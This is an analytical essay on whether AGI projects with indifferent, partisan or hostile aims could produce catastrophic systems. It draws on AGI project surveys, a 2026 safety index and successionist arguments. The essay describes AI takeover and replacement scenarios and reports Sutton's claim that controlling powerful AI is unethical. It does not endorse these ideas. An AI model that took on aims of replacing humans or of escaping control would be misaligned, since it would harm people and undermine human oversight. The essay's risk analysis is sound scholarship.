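# Could a minority of AGI projects without human-friendly aims produce harmful systems?

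## The argument and its premises

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can reason and act across a wide range of domains at or above human level. Definitions differ slightly. *A Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Baum, 2017) requires only reasoning across a wide range of domains, while *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) requires the system to equal or exceed human intelligence in a wide variety of cognitive tasks. Baum describes possible outcomes ranging from help with the world's problems to human extinction.

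Most organisations that try to build AGI say they want to benefit people or advance knowledge. Even if they mean it, there is an obvious worry that a few projects without such aims (here called minority projects) could produce systems as harmful as the people who build or fund them. This worry combines several claims, some much easier to defend than others.

A project has human-friendly aims if the people in charge intend its AGI to benefit people in general, or at least not to harm them. Such aims don't guarantee that the system will behave as intended, and much of the literature on AGI risk concerns this problem. *Responses to catastrophic AGI risk* (Sotala and Yampolskiy, 2015), for example, focuses on systems that behave in unexpected and harmful ways even though their owners meant well.

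A system has intent alignment if it tries to do what its operators want, whatever that is. The same intent-aligned system would try to help patients if a hospital ran it and to find dissidents if a secret police force did. Older writing instead uses the term "friendly AI", which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AGI risk, defined in 2001 as "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" by a system advanced enough to make plans in the real world. This definition depends on the results for people, so a weapon that perfectly obeyed its operators would be intent-aligned but not friendly.

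### The premises

With those terms in hand, the argument runs as follows.

1. Some AGI projects lack human-friendly aims.
2. At least one of these projects can build AGI.
3. The system it builds will serve its makers' aims, or else no human aim.
4. Nobody stops the project or its system in time.
5. So good conduct by most projects does not remove the risk of catastrophe.

Sotala and Yampolskiy define a catastrophe as serious damage to human well-being on a global scale, with ten million or more deaths.

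Stated without qualification, premises 1 to 4 come close to predicting a disaster, and hardly anyone would assert all of them. The argument is better with "there is a real chance that" in front of premises 2, 3 and 4. The conclusion still follows, but the chances now multiply, each conditional on the earlier premises being true. The combined probability can be fairly low even if each step is plausible, just as three coin flips all come up heads only one time in eight.

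The claim that some projects lack human-friendly aims is the easiest to believe. Baum found 45 AGI projects in 2017 and treated the figure as a lower bound, and it would be odd if all of them, and all those he missed, wished people well. But a project also needs the means to act on its aims, and Premise 2 is about whether it has those means in time. If a hostile group builds its AGI ten years after everyone else, the world may already have learned to defend itself.

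Premise 3 rules out the possibility that a sufficiently intelligent system would notice that its makers' aims were bad and choose better ones. The usual argument for this premise is the philosopher Nick Bostrom's orthogonality thesis, the idea that essentially any level of intelligence is compatible with any type of goal. Everitt and colleagues point out that, if this is right, beneficial goals will not emerge by themselves as a system gets smarter. Some writers think instead that superior intelligence inevitably brings more moral behaviour. If they were right, premise 3 would fail for the most capable and therefore most worrying systems.

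The "or else" in premise 3 covers projects that try to make a system serve their aims and fail. Having more resources and staying in operation help with almost any goal, so a powerful system with no regard for people could take what they need, even without malice. Sotala and Yampolskiy conclude that indifference to human survival could be enough to cause human extinction.

If a system serves no human aim, it makes little difference whose aims it was supposed to serve. A well-meaning project whose alignment work fails has built the same kind of system. Alignment failure is therefore a reason to worry about minority projects in particular only if they fail more often than other projects do, or reach AGI when the others would not have. A project's aims directly affect what its system does when alignment succeeds.

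The argument also has to show that a system that serves its makers' aims would cause a catastrophe. This step is easy if the makers want a catastrophe. It is much harder if they want quarterly revenue, because a firm can make a great deal of money without killing anyone and would lose sales if its customers died. Anyone who applies the argument to profit-seeking firms therefore has to explain how the pursuit of profit would lead to mass harm in the particular case.

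### Where the argument came from

In his long technical essay *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001), Yudkowsky asked whether a created mind would be "benevolent or malevolent, safe or uncaring, helpful or hostile", and described the design features that he thought benevolence would require. This advice is for builders who want a benevolent machine and does nothing about those who don't.

Yudkowsky took up that problem seven years later in a book chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), by sorting strategies according to how many people must cooperate. One team can carry out a local strategy, a majoritarian strategy needs most people to cooperate, and a unanimous strategy needs everyone. Societies mostly rely on majoritarian strategies. Before nuclear and biological weapons, a person who broke the rules could do damage, but not on a global scale,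 so it was enough for most people to follow them. He argued that majoritarian strategies work only while no single defector can cause a global catastrophe, and that whether this condition holds for AI depends on what the technology makes possible, not on anyone's choice.

If one harmful AI could destroy humanity, and friendly AIs could neither stop it nor prevent people from building more, safety would require every project to build friendly AI, forever. Yudkowsky compared this to dealing cards from a deck, where the ace of clubs turns up eventually if the dealing continues. This is the minority argument in its purest form, but he considered the scenario unlikely. He put more weight on a first-mover effect, in which the outcome depends mainly on whichever system first crosses a key threshold of intelligence. In that case, a minority project that came first would largely determine the outcome,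 while one that came second would hardly matter. The risk would therefore depend much less on the number of harmful projects than on which project was ahead.

Sotala and Yampolskiy surveyed proposals for dealing with AGI risk, from regulation to the internal design of the systems. They argued that it is not enough for only some AGIs to be safe, a point they called frequently forgotten. Any proposal, they wrote, also needs a mechanism to ensure that most AGIs, perhaps nearly all, either are safe from the start or cannot do considerable harm. They used this point to argue that regulation has to be global, because a single nation's refusal might lead to catastrophe, and that plans to fit AGIs into existing legal and economic institutions need strong enforcement, because some AGIs may never adopt cooperative values whatever their surroundings. Even a slow transition is risky, they argued, because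 it leaves time for many competing AGIs to appear, and those with the fewest goals of the "respect human values" sort may win.

This supports the argument about aims less than it first appears to. Sotala and Yampolskiy say that AGI might give overwhelming military, economic or political power to the groups that control it, and that such groups could use it to plan a political takeover. But they then turn to owners with benign intentions. Their point about unsafe systems applies whatever made the systems unsafe, so an honest mistake by a well-meaning laboratory would support it as well as a plot would. The point also rests on reasoning about systems that did not exist, without any measurement of how often projects go wrong. It does establish the structure of the argument, including the exception in premise 4 that an unsafe system need not be a catastrophe if others can hold it in check.

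Pistono and Yampolskiy (2016) added deliberate malice to the argument in *Unethical Research*. They observed that most publications on AI safety dealt with unintended consequences and that, so far as they knew, nobody had written about people setting out to make malevolent AI. They wanted AI safety researchers to publish work on attacks as well as defences, as computer security researchers do. They distinguished systems that become dangerous by mistake from systems that somebody makes dangerous on purpose, and added that a system need only be neutral towards human needs, not antagonistic to humanity, to do great harm.

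They also listed who might try. The list has eleven entries:

- militaries that want dominance
- governments that want hegemony or control over people
- corporations that pursue monopoly by illegal means
- villains who want to take over the world
- malicious hackers
- doomsday cults
- depressed people who seek death by AI
- psychopaths who want a place in the history books
- criminals who want a proxy to carry the risk
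- people who deny that AI is risky and so ignore caution
- unethical safety researchers who build problematic systems to justify their funding

This is weak evidence. Pistono and Yampolskiy say that the important thing is how common such attempts will be and how many such agents there could be, but they give no numbers for either. Their main support is an analogy with malware. People write computer viruses on purpose now, so, they argue, people will make hazardous intelligent systems on purpose later. That is a good reason to think the motive exists, but it gives little reason to think the means do, because one person with a laptop can write a virus and it is far from clear that the same person could build AGI. The list therefore supports premise 1 but not premise 2.

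### Indifferent, partisan and hostile projects

The entries on that list have little in common beyond the harm they might do. A doomsday cult, for example, is a different problem from a defence ministry. A more useful way to group minority projects is by what they aim for instead of the general good.

An indifferent project pursues only knowledge or profit. One example is a company that would release any system that raised its revenue, without considering how it affected anyone but its customers. A project with the admirable aim of understanding intelligence can also be indifferent, if the people running it don't care what happens once the machine works.

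A partisan project serves a founder, a funder or a state against other people. The standard example is a military programme that seeks dominance over rival countries. Most of the actors Pistono and Yampolskiy list are partisan, from governments seeking hegemony to criminals. The people who run such projects usually expect to live in the world their system creates, which limits what they would choose to do to it. If they keep control of their AGI, the catastrophe to fear is a war or a seizure of power, and extinction is a risk mainly if they lose control.

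A hostile project aims to harm or replace people. A doomsday cult is the obvious example, but the aim also has more respectable defenders. Sotala and Yampolskiy report Hugo de Garis's view that the survival of one planet's inhabitants is irrelevant on a cosmic scale, and that it would be better for machines more intelligent than humans to replace them. They report a similar view from Eric Dietrich, who argues that human extinction would not matter so long as the machines carried on only the good side of humanity. Drawing on Bostrom, they reply that a civilisation of very intelligent machines might not be conscious and might contain little that anyone has reason to value. These published views show that educated people can entertain hostile aims, but little more, since someone can defend such a view without having the engineers and computers to act on it.

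Some projects are hard to classify. A government may sincerely believe that its own dominance would be good for everybody, and plenty of firms want both to do good and to get rich. The test is what the project would do if its aim conflicted with the welfare of outsiders. A firm that would give up revenue to avoid harming them has human-friendly aims, at least in a modest sense. Otherwise it is indifferent, regardless of its mission statement.

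### Bad aims and poor safety work

One of Pistono and Yampolskiy's entries, people who ignore caution because they deny that AI is risky, fits none of these kinds. These people may wish everyone well, and their fault lies in how they handle danger. Safety engagement is what a project does or says about the dangers of its own AGI, and a project can have either good aims or safety engagement without the other.

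| | Engages with the dangers of its AGI | Does not engage |
|---|---|---|
| **Human-friendly aims** | A laboratory that wants broad benefit and tests its systems for dangerous behaviour before release | A laboratory that wants broad benefit, thinks talk of danger is science fiction and tests nothing |
| **No human-friendly aims** | A military programme that wants dominance and takes great care that its system obeys orders | A company that wants only revenue and releases whatever sells |

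People tend to overlook the military programme in the lower left. Its safety work lowers the chance of an accident that would hurt everyone, including the programme's own side. But much of that work makes the system reliably do what its commanders want, which is to gain power over other people. The work could make those people safer or less safe, because a rival's AGI is dangerous to them both when it fails unpredictably and when it works.

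The well-meaning laboratory in the upper right is not a minority project, no matter how reckless it is. A survey that counted careless projects as ill-intentioned would get the size of the minority wrong, as would one that assumed every project with a safety team had good aims.

### When the added risk is material

The argument concludes that good conduct by most projects "does not remove the risk". This is a weak conclusion, because it would hold even if the minority added only a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, which would not justify reorganising AI policy. The claim worth testing is that the minority contributes materially to total risk, which is the chance that AGI from any project, well-meaning or not, causes a catastrophe. The contribution is material if removing the minority projects would lower total risk by enough to act on.

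This definition compares a world with the minority projects to one without them, which is different from asking how dangerous those projects are. If the well-meaning projects together carry a 20% chance of catastrophe and the minority raises the total to 20.1%, a regulator with limited time should spend most of it on the well-meaning projects, even if the people in the minority are frightening. If the well-meaning projects carry 1% and the minority raises the total to 5%, the regulator should focus on the minority instead. The comparison also has to include indirect effects. If a respectable laboratory skips tests because it fears that an unscrupulous rival will build AGI first, part of the resulting risk would disappear without that rival.

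How much a measure must reduce the risk to be justified depends on the measure. Sotala and Yampolskiy offer a comparison with asteroids. Even on a fairly high estimate of one civilisation-threatening impact per hundred thousand years, the chance of one in the next century is about 0.1%, and people generally agree that preventing such impacts is worth studying. A reduction of that size might also justify monitoring minority projects, which takes relatively few resources. Shutting projects down by force, or surveilling every large computer in the world, would require a much larger reduction.

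## Counting AGI projects and classifying their aims

A person could apparently check whether some AGI projects lack human-friendly aims by listing the projects and reading what their members say they want. The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, an American think tank, has tried this twice. Baum listed 45 projects in 2017, and *2020 Survey of Artificial General Intelligence Projects for Ethics, Risk, and Policy* (Fitzgerald, Boddy and Baum, 2020) listed 72.

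### How the surveys found projects

Fitzgerald and colleagues used only public sources. They read the AGI field's journal and conference proceedings, searched the web, and for the first time searched Crunchbase, a database of companies, and GitHub, a site where programmers share code. They counted a project if its members described their work as AGI or were building something that researchers in the field regard as AGI, and if it had shown some activity between 2018 and 2020, even if only an updated website.

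Most of the increase from 45 projects to 72 came from a wider search rather than growth in the field. When Fitzgerald and colleagues applied their search to 2017, they found 70 projects. Most of those Baum had missed were private companies with few staff.

Fitzgerald and colleagues treat their count of 72 projects as a lower bound, partly because they searched mainly in English. They also found six projects that were active in 2017 but had no public website until later, and they suggest that about six more might have gone undetected in 2020. That estimate covers only secret projects that later go public, so it would miss a defence ministry that wanted AGI for strategic advantage and had no reason to launch a website. On the other hand, the researchers excluded 39 self-described AGI projects that showed little or no work on AGI, and they suspect that some had used the term to attract attention.

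The survey's most important omission was groups that worked only on deep learning, which means training neural networks with many layers. Fitzgerald and colleagues deliberately left these groups out unless they said they were trying to build AGI, because there were too many to examine one by one and experts disagreed about whether deep learning could lead to AGI at all. This was a sensible choice in 2020, but deep learning has since produced all of today's leading systems, so the survey is now best read as history. For example, Fitzgerald and colleagues looked carefully at Alibaba and found no AGI project there, but its cloud division is now one of nine companies in a prominent comparison of leading AI developers. Of the other eight, only OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta (then Facebook) had a project on the 2020 list, and four did not yet exist.

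### What the projects said they wanted

Fitzgerald and colleagues classified each project's aims using its public statements. They counted only what a project or its members explicitly said, and ignored context such as the kind of institution or the statements of a parent company. A project could have several goals, so the figures add up to more than 72, the number of projects.

| Stated goal for the AGI | Projects in 2020 |
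|---|---|
| Benefit humanity as a whole | 38 |
| Advance knowledge, or achieve AGI as an intellectual feat | 26 |
| Benefit advanced biological or mechanical beings, perhaps including the AGI (transhumanism) | 5 |
| Make money for its builders | 3 |
| Benefit natural ecosystems | 3 |
| Benefit animals | 3 |
| No goal identified | 18 |

Writers on AGI often worry about projects that seek military advantage or the personal benefit of their builders. No project stated either goal or said it wanted to harm people. Judged by their public statements, no projects were hostile or partisan (serving one group against others), apart from three that wanted to enrich their builders, which are better described as indifferent.

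The number of indifferent projects is harder to determine from the table. Of the 54 projects that stated a goal, 38 mentioned benefiting humanity and 16 did not. Eleven of those 16 gave only intellectual goals. The number that would disregard humanity may be quite different from 16, however. A professor who writes that she wants to understand cognition may care a great deal about what happens to people, but not have thought to say so on a page about her software.

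A bigger problem with the 38 is that only three projects stated profit as a goal, although 45 belonged at least partly to for-profit corporations. Twenty-six of those 45 said they wanted to benefit humanity. Some of the others, such as the American company Graphen, talked about selling AGI as a product, but the coding rules did not allow Fitzgerald and colleagues to infer a profit goal from that. They say the true number of projects with a profit goal is probably higher.

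Selling a product does not show that a company has bad aims. Three of the corporate projects explicitly rejected profit as a goal, and others may see revenue as a way to pay for something better. A company's website does not show whether it would give up revenue to avoid harming outsiders. Any project can claim to be working for humanity, and one with harmful aims has more reason than most to do so. Projects don't have much reason to pretend their aims are harmful, so lies about aims will mostly make the minority look smaller than it is.

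The evidence on military aims has the same weakness. Nine projects had identifiable military links, mostly grants for basic science from American military research agencies. Eight of the nine stated intellectual goals, and Fitzgerald and colleagues reasonably conclude that the researchers and their universities set these goals, with little influence from the funders. They found no sign that any military was pursuing AGI for major strategic purposes. But they could not establish whether 61 of the other projects had military links, and they acknowledge that a serious programme might be classified. A search of public records is unlikely to find such a programme, even though it can identify defence grants to universities.

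### Four answers to one question

Fitzgerald and colleagues also recorded each project's engagement with safety, separately from its aims. Eighteen projects were active, making dedicated efforts on AGI safety. Twelve were moderate, acknowledging the issue but making no dedicated effort. Four were dismissive and argued that the concerns were mistaken. For the remaining 38, more than half of the list, they could find no stance.

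Suppose somebody asks what share of AGI projects are careless. The same data support at least four answers.

| Who counts as careless | Calculation | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Dismissive projects, out of all projects | 4 of 72 | 6% |
| Dismissive projects, out of those with a known stance | 4 of 34 | 12% |
| Dismissive and silent projects | 42 of 72 | 58% |
| All projects not active on safety | 54 of 72 | 75% |

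The 6% figure assumes that every project that is silent about the dangers takes them seriously. The 12% figure assumes that the silent projects resemble the ones that discussed the dangers. This is doubtful, because a company with a safety programme has good reason to advertise it. The 75% figure assumes that the silent projects do no safety work, and it also includes projects that acknowledge the problem without working on it.

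The best estimate of the share of projects that do no safety work is probably 75%, though some of these may do such work privately. This doesn't mean that three quarters of AGI projects are dangerous, because a hobbyist whose program will never do much doesn't need a safety team. Many of the projects on the list were tiny, and some seemed to be one person's hobby.

Treating any of these figures as the share of projects without human-friendly aims would be a worse mistake. Of the 20 projects whose only stated goal was to benefit humanity, 11 were active or moderate on safety and nine were dismissive or silent. Among the 11 purely intellectual projects, only four were active or moderate. Stated benevolence and safety engagement were somewhat related, but too loosely to use one as a measure of the other.

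### Counting projects and weighing them

Every figure so far gives a one-person project the same weight as DeepMind. That works for describing the field but is a bad guide to risk, which depends on who might succeed in building AGI. A more useful measure would be a capacity-weighted share, meaning the minority's share of the resources that matter for building AGI.

The surveyed projects vary widely in size. Fitzgerald and colleagues classed 30 as small (about five full-time people or fewer), 23 as small to medium (5 to 15), 13 as medium (15 to 30), two as medium to large (30 to 50) and four as large (50 or more). The largest had over 100 staff. If each project were in the middle of its band and each of the four large ones had 100 people, the field would have about 1,100 people. The four large projects, 6% of the list, would employ about 37% of them, and the 30 small projects, 42% of the list,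 would employ about 8%.

Any minority of four projects makes up 6% of the list. Four small projects have about 1% of the staff, while the four large ones have 37%. Reporting only the number of projects in the minority therefore omits the most important fact, which is their share of the staff.

Fitzgerald and colleagues point out that staff numbers are a rough measure of capacity. Talent, money, computing power, management and the choice of technical approach matter too, but little public information exists about most of them. The four large projects of 2020 were DeepMind, OpenAI, Blue Brain and the Human Brain Project. The last two were academic efforts based in Lausanne to simulate brains, and neither led to a system nearly as capable as today's best AI. Weighting projects by staff would have been better than counting them equally, but it would still have given half of the top group's weight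 to projects that turned out not to be contenders.

### The leading companies in 2026

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) assesses nine selected companies rather than trying to find every project. The institute, a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks from technology, chose them mainly by how well their models performed on a public leaderboard in April 2026 and whether they were still investing in frontier systems. It also required at least one company each from North America, Europe and Asia. Staff gathered evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, up to 3 June 2026, and seven outside experts graded the companies against absolute standards. Each expert graded the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute averaged the results.

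| Company | Overall grade | Existential safety |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | C | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | D |
| Meta | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | D- | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | F |
| xAI | F | F |
| DeepSeek | F | F |
| Mistral | F | F |

The existential safety column is the most relevant to AGI. It covers a company's strategy for extreme risks, its monitoring and control of its own systems, its safety research and its support for outside researchers. Six of the nine companies failed. Reviewers gave Meta some credit for starting to engage with the subject, but they saw little evidence of engagement or little credible strategy at the other five. They thought even the three leaders had no explicit safety strategy and scored higher mainly because of their research and support for outside researchers.

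A third of leading developers could be called careless based on their overall grades, or two thirds based on their grades for existential safety. As with the 2020 figures, the share depends on where one draws the line. These shares at least describe companies with serious resources, but they cannot be compared with the 2020 shares to find a trend, because the institute chose different developers and graded them by a different method.

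The grades also depend heavily on what companies choose to disclose. The Future of Life Institute could not verify companies' claims and concedes that it is difficult to tell poor transparency from poor practice. It surveyed every company, and the four that did not reply (Alibaba Cloud, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral) have the lowest overall scores of the nine. As with the 38 silent projects, their silence is hard to interpret. Perhaps careless companies don't answer surveys about safety, but answering the survey is also one of the 37 indicators, and a company that doesn't answer gives reviewers less to praise.

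The institute is not a neutral party either. Axios noted in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* that the institute has long advocated aggressive action against catastrophic AI risk and that its panel includes prominent researchers and advocates who share its concerns. One indicator is whether a company has endorsed a call to prohibit developing superintelligence until there is a broad scientific consensus that it is safe and controllable. A company that considers such a ban a mistake can therefore lose marks for its opinion. The grades thus partly reflect a particular view of what responsible conduct requires. This doesn't show that the F grades are wrong, and a sceptical panel might well have failed some of the same companies.

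Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the index penalises open-weight models, whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with the hardware can run and retrain them. It argued that its customers can build in the safety controls they need, and that it is risky for a few companies to decide in private what is safe for everyone else. This is a fair complaint about some indicators, such as the one on preventing users from removing a model's safeguards by retraining it. But it does not explain why Mistral has published no safety framework, or why, in the reviewers' judgement, its leaders downplay the risks of frontier AI.

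Mistral's reply also shows why an F is not evidence of bad aims. Preventing a concentration of power is a human-friendly aim, even if one disagrees with how Mistral pursues it.

Developers' military work gives some evidence about their aims. Between 2024 and 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta reversed earlier bans on military uses of their systems, and xAI and Mistral have also sought defence work. American officials have accused DeepSeek, Z.ai and Alibaba of supporting the Chinese military, which Z.ai and Alibaba deny. Military ties were much weaker in 2020, when a few university laboratories had defence grants. Supplying an army does not by itself make a company partisan, and Anthropic lost a Pentagon contract because it would not allow unrestricted use. But the leading developers no longer divide clearly into benevolent companies and military programmes, because a company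 with human-friendly aims can have a customer who wants an advantage over other people.

The reviewers also found that the leaders of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and xAI had made reassuring public statements that did not match their companies' commercial conduct or positions on legislation. They found, too, that several leading companies had weakened earlier pledges to pause. This is another reason to treat the stated goals in the 2020 survey with caution, since little other evidence of the projects' aims was available.

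The institute lists several comparisons of AI developers by other groups, including the nonprofit SaferAI's ratings of safety frameworks, the website AI Lab Watch and a 2025 OECD report on what companies disclose. These also assess practices and transparency among known developers. The 2020 survey, despite its age, is more informative than any of them about what people across the whole field say they want from AGI.

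### People who would accept being replaced

Most mission statements are too bland to reveal much, but a few AI researchers have openly argued that people should accept, or even welcome, machines that take over from humanity, though they disagree about what should happen to humans.

Hugo de Garis, whose case for replacement Sotala and Yampolskiy reported, predicts in his 2008 paper *The Artilect War* that humanity will divide over whether to build "artilects", godlike machines with mental capacities trillions of trillions of times above the human level. He calls the supporters Cosmists and the opponents Terrans. He says the Cosmists think human concerns "seem pathetic" next to a universe of a trillion trillion stars, want a scientific replacement for religion, and believe humanity's destiny is to be "the stepping stone to the creation of a higher form of being". He also predicts that curiosity,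 commercial momentum and military rivalry between the United States and China will make artilects very hard to stop.

The points about momentum are predictions and give nobody a reason to want artilects. The argument from the size of the universe is meant to provide one, but if being small makes human lives unimportant, it should make artilects unimportant too. De Garis imagines artilects as big as asteroids, which are also tiny next to a trillion trillion stars. The Cosmist needs to show that greater intelligence is valuable in itself, and valuable enough to outweigh the human lives that might be lost for it.

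De Garis also gives the Terrans' case, which is mainly that artilects might come to see people as pests and wipe them out, and he expects a war between the two camps to kill billions. He calls himself "highly ambivalent". When he asked audiences at his talks whether humanity should build artilects despite the risk of extinction, usually 40% to 60% voted in favour. People who attend such talks are not a representative sample, and voting to accept a risk is different from wanting the worst to happen. Still, the result suggests that people interested in AI can be surprisingly willing to risk everyone's lives.

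De Garis was also trying to build the kind of machine he feared. In *Building Gods or Building Our Potential Exterminators?* (2001), he introduced himself as the leader of a team that was starting work on an artificial brain. By 2008 he was directing another brain-building project at Xiamen University in China, with four years of funding. So someone at least partly sympathetic to the Cosmists has run a funded project, though its budget of three million yuan, roughly $400,000 at the time, was never likely to be enough to build a godlike machine.

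Ben Goertzel, who leads the AGI projects OpenCog and SingularityNET, uses "cosmism" to mean something much milder than de Garis does. His *Cosmist Manifesto* describes it as "pursuing joy, growth and freedom for oneself and all beings". According to Fitzgerald and colleagues, de Garis suggests that a world of superior machines may be worth creating even if it eliminates today's humans, while Goertzel holds that humans should be able to decide for themselves whether to continue in it.

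Goertzel's engineering ambitions nevertheless go well past the human level. *OpenCog Hyperon* (Goertzel, Bogdanov and colleagues, 2023) presents a design for AGI and calls human-level intelligence a somewhat arbitrary waypoint on the path to more capable systems. It says the design is not bound to human levels of ethics or compassion, apparently meaning that the design could surpass them. Goertzel is himself worried about partisan projects, and he wants decentralised control of AGI partly to keep early systems away from "centralized entities with narrow goals".

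Goertzel's SingularityNET is one of the five projects that stated transhumanist goals in 2020. A project that aims to benefit future machines can also aim to benefit people, so those goals alone don't make it hostile. The difficulty for Goertzel's position is keeping the promise that people can choose to remain as they are. They can do so only if far more powerful beings continue to respect that choice, which depends largely on whether the builders' respect for it carries over into what they build.

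The best-known scientist with views of this kind is Richard Sutton, who won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, and helped found reinforcement learning, a method by which machines learn from rewards. In a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he gave a four-step argument that succession to digital intelligence or to technologically augmented humans is inevitable.

1. No government or organisation gives humanity a single, dominant view of how the world should be run.
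2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The first step of Sutton's argument resembles the minority argument. If nobody can decide for everyone, a successor can still be built even if most people refuse to build one. The fourth step is the least secure, because the cleverest people do not run most countries, and power also depends on institutions, weapons and numbers. Still, the gap between humans and a superintelligence might be large enough to outweigh these. Sutton's conclusion is also weaker than it may sound. It allows the successors to be augmented humans, and it leaves open how fast they would take over and whether ordinary people would survive.

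Inevitable things can be terrible, so Sutton needs separate reasons for welcoming succession. He thinks that understanding intelligence would complete a project people have pursued for thousands of years and begin a new stage in the history of the universe, in which intelligent beings come about by design instead of by reproduction. He thinks people should be proud of bringing this about. He told Patel that people can choose whether to see AIs as humanity's offspring or as alien and horrifying. He also thinks the present state of the world is "pretty bad", which makes him more open to change than someone who is happy with it. *The future of AI*, the abstract of a talk by Sutton, recommends meeting this development with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure".

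He also makes a moral argument against control. According to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?*, an account of another of his talks, he said it would be unethical to treat powerful AI systems as slaves. This argument has some force if such systems have interests of their own. But people could respect those interests by building fewer such systems or building them more slowly, and the argument doesn't oblige anyone to create a successor.

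Patel accepted the four steps but objected to the pride. He argued that calling AIs offspring offers little reassurance, because the Nazis were human and nobody should be relaxed about a future generation of Nazis taking power. He compared AI to a revolution, where it makes sense to ask what kind of change it would bring before joining. He suggested giving AIs robust values, such as honesty and a willingness to refuse harmful requests, much as parents try to raise decent children without planning their careers. Sutton doubted that there are values everyone can agree on, but he was sympathetic to teaching general principles and added that any change should be voluntary.

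Some advocates of AI successors focus on the successor's quality. In *Richard Sutton*, an episode of his podcast *The Trajectory*, Daniel Faggella interviewed Sutton for a series on how to define and create a "worthy successor". The term implies that many possible machines would be unworthy. Anyone who wanted a worthy successor would have a strong reason to work carefully, since a botched system might destroy humanity and put nothing of value in its place. A project with this goal could have excellent safety engagement and still lack human-friendly aims if its idea of worth gave no weight to the people being replaced.

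Whether Sutton's own view is hostile in this sense depends on how seriously one takes his condition that change be voluntary. A project that kept to this condition would not force replacement on anyone, but it is hard to see how a project could keep to it. Billions of people will not all agree to a successor, and Sutton's argument starts from the fact that no authority can agree on their behalf. Anyone who goes ahead will therefore do so without the consent of many of the people affected.

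## Whether a system takes on the aims of its creators and funders

A builder who wants to rule people, or to see machines replace them, still has to give a machine that aim. People who worry about minority projects often assume that this happens automatically, and that an AGI will therefore be as harmful as whoever made or funded it. The evidence on whether a system takes on its makers' aims is mixed. Even if it does, there is little reason to expect it to do about as much harm as its makers would have done themselves, because it could easily do far more or far less.

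### How aims get into a model

Developers don't program a modern AI model's aims line by line. The deep learning pioneer Yoshua Bengio explains in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers design only how a system learns, and that what it learns is so complex and opaque that they can't easily rule out hidden intentions. Developers can still push a model towards their own aims in at least four ways.

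A system's creators and funders can start shaping its aims through the training data. A language model first learns to predict the next word in a very large body of text, and it picks up opinions along with grammar. A developer who removes criticism of a government from that text, or adds a lot of praise, changes which opinions the model can pick up.

Next, in feedback training, people or other models compare the model's answers, and further training makes the preferred kind of answer more likely. The raters use the developer's guidelines, so a company that tells them to prefer patriotic answers will tend to get a model that gives patriotic answers.

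Many developers also write a specification, which describes how the model should behave. Anthropic, for example, has trained models to criticise and revise their own answers using a list of written principles. A specification is the most explicit of the four methods, but the model may learn something other than what the developer intended.

Finally, an operator can give the model instructions, usually in a system prompt, which is text that comes before every conversation and that users don't normally see. The operator can change this text in minutes without altering the model's parameters. The operator may be a customer who had no part in building the model, so a benevolent company's model can end up being used by someone with quite different aims.

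### How owners and funders steer a project

Most funders influence a system indirectly, by appointing and dismissing the people who write its training data and system prompts, deciding how much computing power to pay for, and choosing which products to launch and when. A military sponsor can ask for a system that picks targets, and an investor can make the next payment depend on revenue. Governments can also steer projects they don't own. Since 2023, for example, Chinese rules have required public generative AI services to uphold "core socialist values".

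A funder's power depends largely on what it can take away. A university laboratory with several grants can ignore one sponsor's wider ambitions, which may be why most of the military-linked projects in the 2020 survey stated intellectual goals. A company with a single wealthy owner has less freedom. Staff can resist too. In 2018 thousands of Google employees objected to Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and Google decided not to renew the contract.

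Goertzel (2021) argues in *The General Theory of General Intelligence* that AGI will not develop mature ethics if it emerges from systems that "unquestioningly pursue the goals of their military or corporate creators". He thinks ethical maturity requires experiment and self-reflection, and that the best-funded teams have little use for either. He summarises their work as "selling, killing, spying and gambling".

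This is Goertzel's opinion, and he leads a rival project built on the opposite principle. He offers no experiment comparing a corporate system with a decentralised one developed alongside it. Even if he is right, the resulting system would lack much of a conscience, but it would not necessarily share its sponsor's ambitions. An advertising company's AGI might care only about advertising.

### Political opinions in language models

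Political opinions are the easiest place to look for evidence that makers influence their models. Buyl, Rogiers and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Reflect the Ideology of their Creators*, compared 19 models from companies and research groups in eight countries. They asked each model to describe 3,991 politically relevant people, in as many of the six official United Nations languages as it supported. They then showed each description to the same model in a new conversation and asked it to rate the writer's probable opinion of the person on a five-point scale from very negative to very positive.

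The method is indirect because models tend to give inconsistent answers to direct questions about their politics, and small changes in wording can alter the result. A request for information about Edward Snowden is also closer to what ordinary users type than a political questionnaire is.

The differences between countries were mostly predictable. American models answering in English were more favorable to Hong Kong opposition politicians and Chinese human rights activists. Chinese models answering in Chinese were mostly more favorable to Soviet, North Korean, Russian and Chinese leaders. The language of the question and the region where the model came from each made a difference, so Buyl and colleagues infer that developers' design choices matter as well as the text available in each language.

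Models from companies in the same country also differed. Google's Gemini was more favourable to people associated with inclusion, equality and the environment, while xAI's Grok was more favourable to those associated with national sovereignty and centralised authority. In China, Baidu's model leaned towards economic strategy and central planning, and Alibaba's towards sustainability and disadvantaged groups. Buyl and colleagues suggest that Baidu was targeting Chinese customers and Alibaba an international market. If so, the companies' commercial aims affected their models even though both companies answer to the same government.

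The title of their paper nevertheless overstates what they measured. They did not ask any creators about their ideology, so they could not check whether a model's ideology matched that of the people who built it. They say they did not try to identify the causes of the differences. And because each model rated its own descriptions, some of the apparent disagreement about a politician could be disagreement about what counts as a positive description.

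One result is especially hard to reconcile with the simple theory that models inherit their owners' politics. The models from OpenAI and Anthropic were politically similar to xAI's Grok 1.5, while Meta's were closer to Google's. Yet Elon Musk, who controlled xAI, has very public political opinions that Anthropic's leaders do not share.

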